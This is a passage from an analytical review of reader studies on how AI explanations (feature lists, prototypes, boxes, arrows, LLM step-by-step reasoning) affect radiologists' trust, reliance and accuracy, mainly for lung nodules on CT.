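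The results on confidence are also unclear. Participants mostly became more confident in their own assessments after seeing the output, whether or not they saw the features. The type of output made no significant difference to these changes until the researchers adjusted for whether the software and the participant had found the same nodules.

**Why trust fell.** Some participants told the researchers they had noticed nodules of similar size and shape with different malignancy predictions. Suppose the software lists two nodules as solid, smooth and 8 mm across, but classifies one as malignant and the other as benign. Someone who sees only the classifications may assume that the nodules differ in some important way, but the lists show no difference that could justify the result. For these participants, the most important part of the software, its malignancy prediction, still felt like a black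 box.

Ewals and colleagues suggest that the loss of trust may have been appropriate because the model could be inaccurate and inconsistent. The software's output partly supports this. Even when it classified a nodule as malignant with high confidence, the displayed chance that it was right was only 38%, and it marked at least one false nodule in four of the seven scans.

But two expert radiologists had annotated the listed features by hand, while participants believed the software had produced them. The model may have had a sound basis for classifying two similar nodules differently, such as a vessel running into one of them, that a list of four features would not include. If so, participants lost trust in the model because of an explanation that did not describe it. The experiment cannot show which account is right, because the questionnaire measured trust in the software as a whole, not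 in its output for each nodule.

The design therefore tests the effect of showing plausible features next to a score, not the effect of a faithful explanation. Ewals and colleagues say it would be valuable for software to show how much each feature contributed to the prediction, as SHAP values do. Showing these contributions might have resolved some of the apparent contradictions, or revealed that the listed features had little influence.

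All seven patients had cancer, which limits what the study can show about follow-up decisions. Participants' follow-up advice matched the guidelines in 94 of 140 assessments without the software and in 100 with it. Most changes were toward earlier follow-up, which suited these patients but would often be unnecessary in a group with mostly benign nodules.

The tutorial had a clearer benefit than the features. It raised participants' average score from 5.7 to 8.6 on an 11-question test of the software's abilities and limits. Scores did not improve further after participants used the software on seven scans, even among those who saw the features. Participants also wanted the tutorial to cover how the developers had trained and validated the model. The Swedish breast radiologists in the earlier survey wanted similar information.

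### Explanations of right and wrong advice

Good explanations should make doctors more likely to accept correct advice and to reject wrong advice. Gallée et al. tested both by choosing cases so that the model was wrong in half of them. They used Proto-Caps, the network that rates a nodule's attributes and shows a typical example of each. Six radiologists at the university hospital in Ulm, Germany, took part, four of them with more than nine years of experience. They assessed 36 nodules from LIDC-IDRI, 12 at each of three levels of explanation:

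- the model's malignancy rating alone;
- the malignancy rating with scores for attributes such as margin and spiculation;
- the malignancy rating with attribute scores and a prototype image for each attribute.

The radiologists rated each nodule's malignancy, how certain they were and how confident they were in the model's output. An answer counted as correct if it was within one point of the reference rating. Their accuracy followed this pattern:

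| What the radiologists saw | When the model was right | When the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Malignancy rating alone | Lowest | Baseline |
| With attribute scores | Higher | About the same as baseline |
| With attribute scores and prototypes | Highest | Below baseline |

When the model was right, the radiologists were on average "rather confident" in it at all three levels of explanation, but when it was wrong, their confidence tended to increase with the amount of explanation. In a later article, *Proto-Caps*, the researchers call the explanations persuasive because they drew radiologists toward the model's answer whether or not it was correct.

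The prototypes may have caused the harm, since attribute scores alone did not lower accuracy when the model was wrong. An image of a real nodule with marked spicules may make "spiculation 5" more convincing without making it more accurate. However, the levels apparently used different nodules, so the nodules shown with prototypes may have been more misleading. Six radiologists each saw six wrong outputs per level, so each result for wrong advice comes from only 36 answers. Gallée et al. describe these results as tendencies and call the study a primary investigation.

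The radiologists also worked under unusual conditions. They saw each nodule in a single two-dimensional slice with a fixed lung window, whereas they normally scroll through the scan and adjust the window themselves. They also had no earlier scans or information about the patient. Gallée et al. suspect that these conditions made them less sure of themselves and easier to influence.

The reference ratings are the LIDC-IDRI radiologists' opinions, not diagnoses, so some outputs counted as wrong may have been right about the patient.

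**When the benefit outweighs the harm.** Whether a persuasive explanation helps overall depends on how often the model is right. Suppose, for illustration, that an explanation raises radiologists' accuracy by 5 percentage points when the model is right and lowers it by 20 when the model is wrong. If the model is right in a share p of cases, then

average change = 5p − 20(1 − p)

The change is zero when p is 0.8. A model that is right 93% of the time, as Proto-Caps is on the LIDC-IDRI ratings, would produce a gain of about 3 points, while one that is right 70% of the time would produce a loss of 2.5 points. The same explanation could therefore help with obvious nodules and hurt with difficult ones, where doctors most want advice. The formula also weights all errors equally, although a missed cancer is usually worse than an unnecessary scan.

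The radiologists liked the explanations. Five of the six said the attribute scores somewhat helped them determine malignancy, and three said the same of the prototypes. They described the explanations as a second opinion and a reminder of the criteria they already use. One wrote that the examples can "help to focus the radiologist's eye once again" on parts of the finding they had missed at first. Several also worried that inexperienced colleagues would rely too heavily on the software. These opinions were poor evidence of the explanations' effects, because the radiologists could not tell which persuasive explanations supported a wrong answer.

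### Trust and willingness to reconsider

In a survey by Santos and colleagues, radiologists said they trusted the software's detection more than its diagnosis. The researchers compared the survey answers with how much the software helped each radiologist on the 240 cases, 95 of which were cancers. The software's average effect was 6.25% among the five radiologists willing to reconsider a first impression and 3.02% among the other seven.

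The difference was statistically significant (P = 0.028), but the confidence interval for the five ran from −1.95% to 8.35%, so their true benefit is very uncertain. It is also unclear whether open-minded radiologists learned more from the software, or whether radiologists who found it helpful then described themselves as more open to its suggestions.

The finding resembles a result from the DeepFAN trial, in which radiologists kept their wrong first impressions despite good advice. But Zhu and colleagues found no link between attitude toward AI and accuracy with the software, while Santos and colleagues report that trust and positive attitudes were associated with larger benefits. The two groups used different software and questionnaires, and twelve readers are too few to settle the question in either study.

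Radiologists' willingness to reconsider helps only if the advice is usually right. Those who readily change their minds will also accept more wrong suggestions unless they can tell them from right ones. An explanation could make that easier, but Santos and colleagues did not vary the explanation, so we cannot tell from their results whether it would.

### Comparing the designs

The six reader studies differ in what readers saw, how researchers measured trust and whether the results separate right advice from wrong.

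| Study | Readers and cases | What readers saw | Measure of trust | Results for wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 12 readers, 300 nodules | Score and chart of malignancy rates | None reported | Not separate |
| Voyton and colleagues | 16 readers, 480 patients | Score, malignancy rate, pictures and size | None reported | Not separate |
| Zhu and colleagues | 12 readers, 463 nodules | "Benign" or "malignant" | General attitude toward AI | Correctness of the advice included in the analysis |
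| Santos and colleagues | 12 readers, 240 cases | Detected nodules and cancer risk | Survey, with separate ratings for detection and diagnosis | Not separate |
| Ewals and colleagues | 20 readers, 7 scans | Classification and confidence, with or without four features | Twelve statements, at three points in time | Not separate |
| Gallée et al. | 6 readers, 36 nodules | Malignancy rating, with or without attributes and prototypes | Confidence in each output | Separate |

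The last two studies seem to disagree: explanations reduced trust in the Dutch study but tended to increase confidence in wrong outputs in the German one. The source of the features may explain the difference. Experts annotated the features in the Dutch study, so they were probably accurate even when the model's classification was wrong, and a mismatch between the features and the classification could reveal the error. Proto-Caps produces both the attributes and the malignancy rating. If it mistakes a vessel for a spicule, it may raise both the spiculation score and the malignancy rating, and the explanation will seem to confirm the error. A radiologist can catch the mistake only by checking the attribute against the scan, which is difficult with a single slice.

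If this is right, features from a source independent of the model could expose its errors better, although they would not explain how it reached its prediction. Neither study tested this directly. The difference could also come from how the researchers measured trust.

An average trust score can hide the most important effect of explanations, which is to help radiologists recognize when the software is wrong. Suppose a radiologist rates confidence in the software at 4 out of 5 for every nodule. With explanations, the rating rises to 4.5 when the software is right and falls to 2 when it is wrong. If the software is right 80% of the time, the average is 0.8 × 4.5 + 0.2 × 2 = 4.0, the same as before. A general questionnaire would show no change, although the radiologist had become much better at recognizing errors. Ratings for each output, as in the German study, can reveal this improvement,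 but only if a study includes enough wrong outputs.

The number needed is far larger than either study had. Suppose radiologists accept 40% of wrong advice when they see a score alone and 50% when they also see an explanation. To have an 80% chance of detecting this increase at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 − 0.4)² ≈ 384

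readings of wrong advice in each group. The German study had 36 at each level of explanation. The true requirement would be higher than 384, because readings by the same radiologist or of the same nodule tend to be alike.

A trial the size of DeepFAN's could come close. The software was wrong about roughly 45 of the 463 nodules, so the twelve radiologists made about 540 readings with wrong advice. A third round that added the attributes DeepFAN already estimates to the same cards would have measured how the explanation affected readings when the advice was right and when it was wrong.

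As of December 2026, no published reader study of adequate size appears to have varied only the explanation for lung nodules on CT. The nearest recent work is *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, from July 2026, which covers how far a known lung cancer has spread. Ten radiologists each staged three cases, first alone, then with mock AI advice, and finally with an explanation of that advice. They could revise their answer after the advice and again after the explanation, so the changes made at each step can be counted separately. The design would work for nodules too, but 30 readings are too few to measure how often explanations lead radiologists to accept or reject wrong advice.

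## Evidence on explanations from other imaging tasks

The two nodule studies that compared a score with and without reasons had 20 and 6 readers. Experiments with other medical images have had as many as 223 readers. One included 429 readings in which the advice was wrong, compared with 36 at each level of explanation in the German nodule study. These experiments give a better idea of how doctors respond to explanations, but their results may not carry over to nodules.

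The main obstacle to applying this evidence to lung nodule diagnosis is that the tasks differ. A doctor may overlook a collapsed lung on a chest X-ray but recognize it as soon as someone points to it. Pointing to a nodule helps much less with diagnosis, because the doctor already knows where it is. X-rays are also flat images, whereas CT scans are three-dimensional.

The explanations also differ, because in both chest X-ray experiments described below, radiologists drew them by hand without software. As in the Dutch nodule study, the results therefore show the effect of plausible explanations, not faithful ones.

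### Boxes, examples and arrows on chest X-rays

In 2022, researchers asked 220 American physicians to diagnose eight chest X-rays each with advice from a fictitious AI tool. Of these, 132 worked in radiology and 88 in internal or emergency medicine, and three-quarters were residents. They looked at each X-ray first, then saw a suggested diagnosis, a confidence level between 65% and 94% and an explanation. They could accept, edit or reject the suggestion.

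The researchers randomly assigned each physician one of two kinds of explanation. One was a box around the region that supposedly led to the diagnosis, which gives much the same information as a heat map. The other was a typical X-ray of the suggested disease, similar to the prototypes in Proto-Caps. Each physician received correct advice on six cases and incorrect advice on two, also chosen at random.

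| Advice | Correct diagnoses, box | Correct diagnoses, example | Time on advice, box | Time on advice, example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 92.8% | 85.3% | 19.0 s | 22.7 s |
| Incorrect | 23.6% | 26.1% | 19.6 s | 23.5 s |

When the advice was correct, physicians who saw boxes were 7.5 percentage points more accurate than those who saw examples. When it was incorrect, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. If the readings are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from about 11 points worse with boxes to 6 points better, so boxes could still make physicians considerably less accurate than examples do.

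Whether the advice was correct affected physicians' accuracy far more than how the tool explained it. Some physicians saw an X-ray with correct advice and others saw the same X-ray with incorrect advice. Overall accuracy was 89% with correct advice and 25% with incorrect advice. For one X-ray of a broken rib, 54% of physicians diagnosed the fracture when the tool suggested it, but only 14% (8 of 58) did when the tool suggested a lung nodule. Neither kind of explanation did much to protect physicians from incorrect advice. Every physician saw an explanation, so the experiment cannot show whether either kind is better than none.

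The researchers also measured "simple trust," which is how far a physician's diagnosis moved toward or away from the advice per second of consideration. Boxes increased it by about the same amount whether the advice was right or wrong, which the researchers describe as reliance without verification. A quick diagnosis does not prove that a physician skipped the check, since a box also shortens the search for the relevant spot. But if physicians had used the boxes to check the advice more efficiently, they should have caught more of the wrong suggestions, and they did not.

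The physicians seem not to have noticed these effects. The kind of explanation did not significantly affect how useful they found the advice or how confident they were in their diagnoses. A survey of their preferences would therefore not have revealed the difference in accuracy.

*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) did compare advice with and without an explanation. Its cases came from the same collection, so the two experiments' images are not independent. The 223 participants were 106 radiologists and 117 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who often have to read X-rays at night without a radiologist. Each saw eight cases with written findings and a diagnosis. Half the cases were meant to have arrows pointing to the relevant area, but the researchers had to leave two cases out of the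 analysis.

Arrows raised accuracy by 5.7 percentage points among the non-radiologists (P = 0.042) and by 3.4 points among the radiologists, which was not statistically significant. Confidence hardly changed in either group.

All the advice in this experiment was correct, and a diagnosis counted as accurate if the physician agreed with the advice. The result therefore shows that arrows make physicians more likely to agree with correct advice, but they might have the same effect when the advice is wrong. Gaube and colleagues think their participants would have failed to dismiss inaccurate advice, as physicians often did in an earlier experiment with the same materials.

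### Step-by-step reasoning from a language model

A written explanation can give reasons that a box or an arrow cannot. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 patients each, for a total of 2,020 assessments. Each case had a short description and one or two CT or MRI images, and the radiologists typed their diagnosis instead of choosing from a list.

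The researchers randomly assigned the radiologists to four groups. One worked without help, and the others received advice from GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, in different forms:

- a bare diagnosis, with little or no reasoning;
- a differential diagnosis, which listed five possible diseases from most to least likely, with a short justification for each;
- step-by-step reasoning that led to a single diagnosis.

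| Form of advice | Model's own accuracy | Change in radiologists' accuracy (95% interval), points | Followed correct advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare diagnosis | 75% | +5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Differential diagnosis | 65% | +2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 91–94% | 30% |

The changes are relative to the group without help. For the differential diagnosis, the model's accuracy and the rates of following advice refer to the disease at the top of the list. A radiologist "followed" the advice if their diagnosis matched it, even if they would have reached the same diagnosis alone. The ranges show how the rate of following advice varied depending on whether the explanation was correct.

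Only step-by-step reasoning clearly improved accuracy. Accuracy was also 7.2 points higher with the reasoning than with the diagnosis alone, although the interval for that difference runs from 0.3 to 14.2. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helps radiologists notice when the model is wrong.

Their figures support this only in comparison with the differential diagnosis. Radiologists followed wrong advice about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with a bare diagnosis. The benefit came more from radiologists accepting correct advice. They also followed correct diagnoses at least as often when the reasoning was faulty (94%) as when it was sound (91%), which suggests many did not check the steps closely.

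Part of the benefit may come from better advice rather than better explanations. When asked to reason step by step, GPT-4 diagnosed 16 of the 20 cases correctly, one more than when asked for only a diagnosis. That extra case could account for up to 5 points of the 7.2-point benefit. But the advantage of step-by-step reasoning remained after the researchers adjusted for whether the model's diagnoses and explanations were correct.

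But the advantage disappeared in another check, limited to cases where all three forms of advice were equally right or equally wrong. Judging by the published percentages, there were eight such cases. Radiologists were right 90% of the time with a diagnosis alone, 96% with a differential diagnosis and 94% with step-by-step reasoning. These cases were fairly easy, since the group without help was right 78% of the time, and the check excluded those where the form of advice could matter most.

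The differential diagnosis had the most worrying result, because radiologists usually accepted its top suggestion even when it was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diseases looks complete, so the reader stops thinking of others. The result may also be partly due to the cases, because the top suggestion was wrong in seven, compared with five for the bare diagnosis and four for step-by-step reasoning, and the additional cases may have been especially misleading.

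For nodules, step-by-step reasoning would probably be a short argument from attributes, such as "14 mm, spiculated, in an upper lobe, therefore suspicious." A radiologist can check each attribute against the scan. In the experiment, the descriptions sometimes already stated what the scans showed, so readers could check part of the reasoning against the text. The researchers acknowledge that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer.

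### When more explanation does not help

Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2024), in *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy*, increased the amount of explanation in stages. They asked 28 clinicians, 17 of them radiologists, to classify breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant. After ten images without help, the clinicians assessed four more sets of ten, and the software showed more each time:

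1. its diagnosis alone;
2. the probability of each possible diagnosis;
3. the location of the suspected tumor as well;
4. the location with areas of high and low confidence marked.

Trust did not change significantly from one stage to the next. Accuracy was about 7 percentage points lower in the two stages that showed the tumor's location than in the stage with the diagnosis alone. In the last stage, the clinicians also took longer and found the advice harder to understand. They were still more accurate with any version of the software than without it.

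Everyone went through the stages in the same order, so the drop in accuracy may have another cause. The clinicians may have been tired by the third stage, or its images may have been harder. With only ten images per stage, one more image that everyone got wrong would lower accuracy by up to 10 percentage points.

*Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025), a companion article on the same 28 clinicians, examines the effect of the displayed probabilities. When the software's highest probability was below 90%, clinicians trusted its advice slightly less, agreed with it less often and took longer to decide. This is sensible if the probabilities are well calibrated.

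The article also concludes that high probabilities led to over-reliance, but the numbers behind this are doubtful. It reports a 1.5-point drop in accuracy with high probabilities as statistically significant (P = 0.020) and an 8.7-point drop with low probabilities as not significant (P = 0.675). The other outcomes suggest that the researchers measured both effects with similar precision, so the larger drop should have the smaller P value. The P values may have been swapped. If so, the significant drop occurred when the software's predictions were uncertain, possibly just because those images were harder.

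*Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* reports a more favorable result, but for a different outcome. Ten radiologists staging lung cancer rated explanations based on the parts of the input that mattered, on higher-level clinical concepts, and on how the algorithm works in general. Each kind made them more willing to adopt the software than a black box would. They also found the explanations useful for confirming or challenging the software's advice, although they saw a trade-off between depth and ease of use. These ratings show that radiologists welcome explanations, but not that explanations make their staging more accurate.

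### Trust and appropriate reliance

Trust is an attitude, which researchers usually measure by asking people about it, while reliance is behavior, such as changing a diagnosis to match the software's. Reliance is appropriate when doctors follow correct advice and reject wrong advice. A simple measure of this is the share of correct advice they follow minus the share of wrong advice they follow. Someone who accepts all advice or rejects all of it scores 0, however much they trust the software.

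In the language-model experiment, three groups of radiologists rated their advice as about equally helpful, but they differed in how often they followed correct rather than wrong suggestions. When the model's explanation was faulty, radiologists followed correct suggestions more often than wrong ones by about 51 percentage points with a bare diagnosis and 64 with step-by-step reasoning. With a differential diagnosis, they followed wrong suggestions more often, by 5 points.

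Most research has measured only clinicians' trust in AI. Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024), in *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust*, searched for studies up to March 2023 that measured how explanations affect practicing clinicians' trust. They found only ten, seven of which involved medical images. Of those seven, four found a positive association between explanations and trust, two found little or no effect, and one reached no clear conclusion. The reviewers judged all ten to have a moderate or higher risk of bias.

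Counting the positive results also overstates their strength. One comes from a survey of 295 physicians in Taiwan, in which those who perceived AI's results as explainable were more inclined to trust and use it. Such a survey cannot show that adding an explanation would change anyone's trust. In another study, about 70% of pathologists agreed that explanations had increased their trust, but an increase is desirable only if they previously trusted the software too little.

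The review counts the experiment by Gaube and colleagues among those with little or no effect, although arrows made the non-radiologists more accurate. That classification is open to question because arrows slightly raised the physicians' ratings of the advice's quality, which included a question about trust, but had no clear effect on their confidence in their own diagnoses. Whether explanations are found to increase trust can therefore depend on which question the reviewers count.

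A broader review shows that the problem has persisted. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, examined 140 studies published up to October 2025, of which 57 measured trust. Some used more than one method:

| How researchers measured trust | Studies |
|---|---|
| Asking participants to rate it | 41 |
| Interviews and other qualitative methods | 19 |
| Observing behavior, such as how often clinicians overrode the software | 17 |
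| Comparing trust with whether the advice was correct | 6 |

Only the last method directly measures whether trust is appropriate. Strong and colleagues warn against treating greater stated trust as evidence of appropriate reliance. Explanations and displays of uncertainty were prominent in 53 of the 140 studies. Many reported that these features improved understanding and accuracy, but 22 found that the format mattered and that some formats increased mental effort or over-reliance.

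### Conditions under which explanations help

The best-tested condition for explanations to help is that the advice is correct. The chest X-ray experiment with boxes and example images randomly assigned which physicians received correct advice, and boxes improved accuracy only when the advice was correct. The six radiologists in the German nodule study showed a similar tendency. But the chest X-ray experiment had no group without explanations, so it leaves open whether boxes make wrong advice more harmful.

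Gaube and colleagues' evidence that explanations help less expert readers more is weaker than their title suggests. Arrows had a statistically significant effect on non-radiologists and not on radiologists, but the researchers did not test whether the two effects differed. The published P values imply that a gap of about 2 percentage points between them could easily arise by chance. Radiologists also had less room to improve because they were already right in most cases, and arrows noticeably helped them on the hardest case.

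Boxes did not consistently help less expert readers more, either. When the advice was correct, boxes helped non-radiologists more than examples did only if the tool displayed high confidence, and helped radiologists more only if it displayed low confidence. The researchers had drawn tighter boxes and chosen more typical examples for high-confidence advice, so either the displayed percentage or the quality of the explanation could have caused this difference.

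Strong and colleagues noticed larger gains from AI in general among less experienced clinicians, but describe this as a hypothesis, not a finding. They also point to evidence that these clinicians are more likely to accept wrong advice uncritically. Physicians' ratings in the box experiment are consistent with this. On a scale from −4 to 4, radiologists rated correct advice 1.2 points more useful than incorrect advice, while other physicians rated it only 0.4 points more useful. An explanation that helps junior doctors accept good advice may therefore also make them more likely to accept bad advice.

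An explanation plausibly helps more when the reader can compare it with the image. A box marks part of the patient's own X-ray, whereas an example image shows another patient's. Step-by-step reasoning gives the reader individual claims to check. Boxes and step-by-step reasoning both did better than the alternatives when the advice was correct, but neither experiment varied how easy the explanation was to check. Other differences could also explain the results, since boxes took less time to read than examples and step-by-step reasoning came with more accurate advice.

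However, making an explanation checkable may not be enough if readers accept it without checking. Clinicians were less accurate when the software showed a tumor's location, even though this is easy to compare with an ultrasound image. If boxes and step-by-step reasoning helped because readers could check them, readers should have rejected more wrong advice. They did not reject more with boxes than with examples, or with step-by-step reasoning than with a bare diagnosis.

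Researchers could test whether marking features on the scan helps radiologists catch errors in nodule assessment. One group would see only the word "spiculated", while another would see the same word with the supposed spicules marked on the scan. If the marks help, the second group should reject more of the scores that result from mistaking a blood vessel for a spicule.
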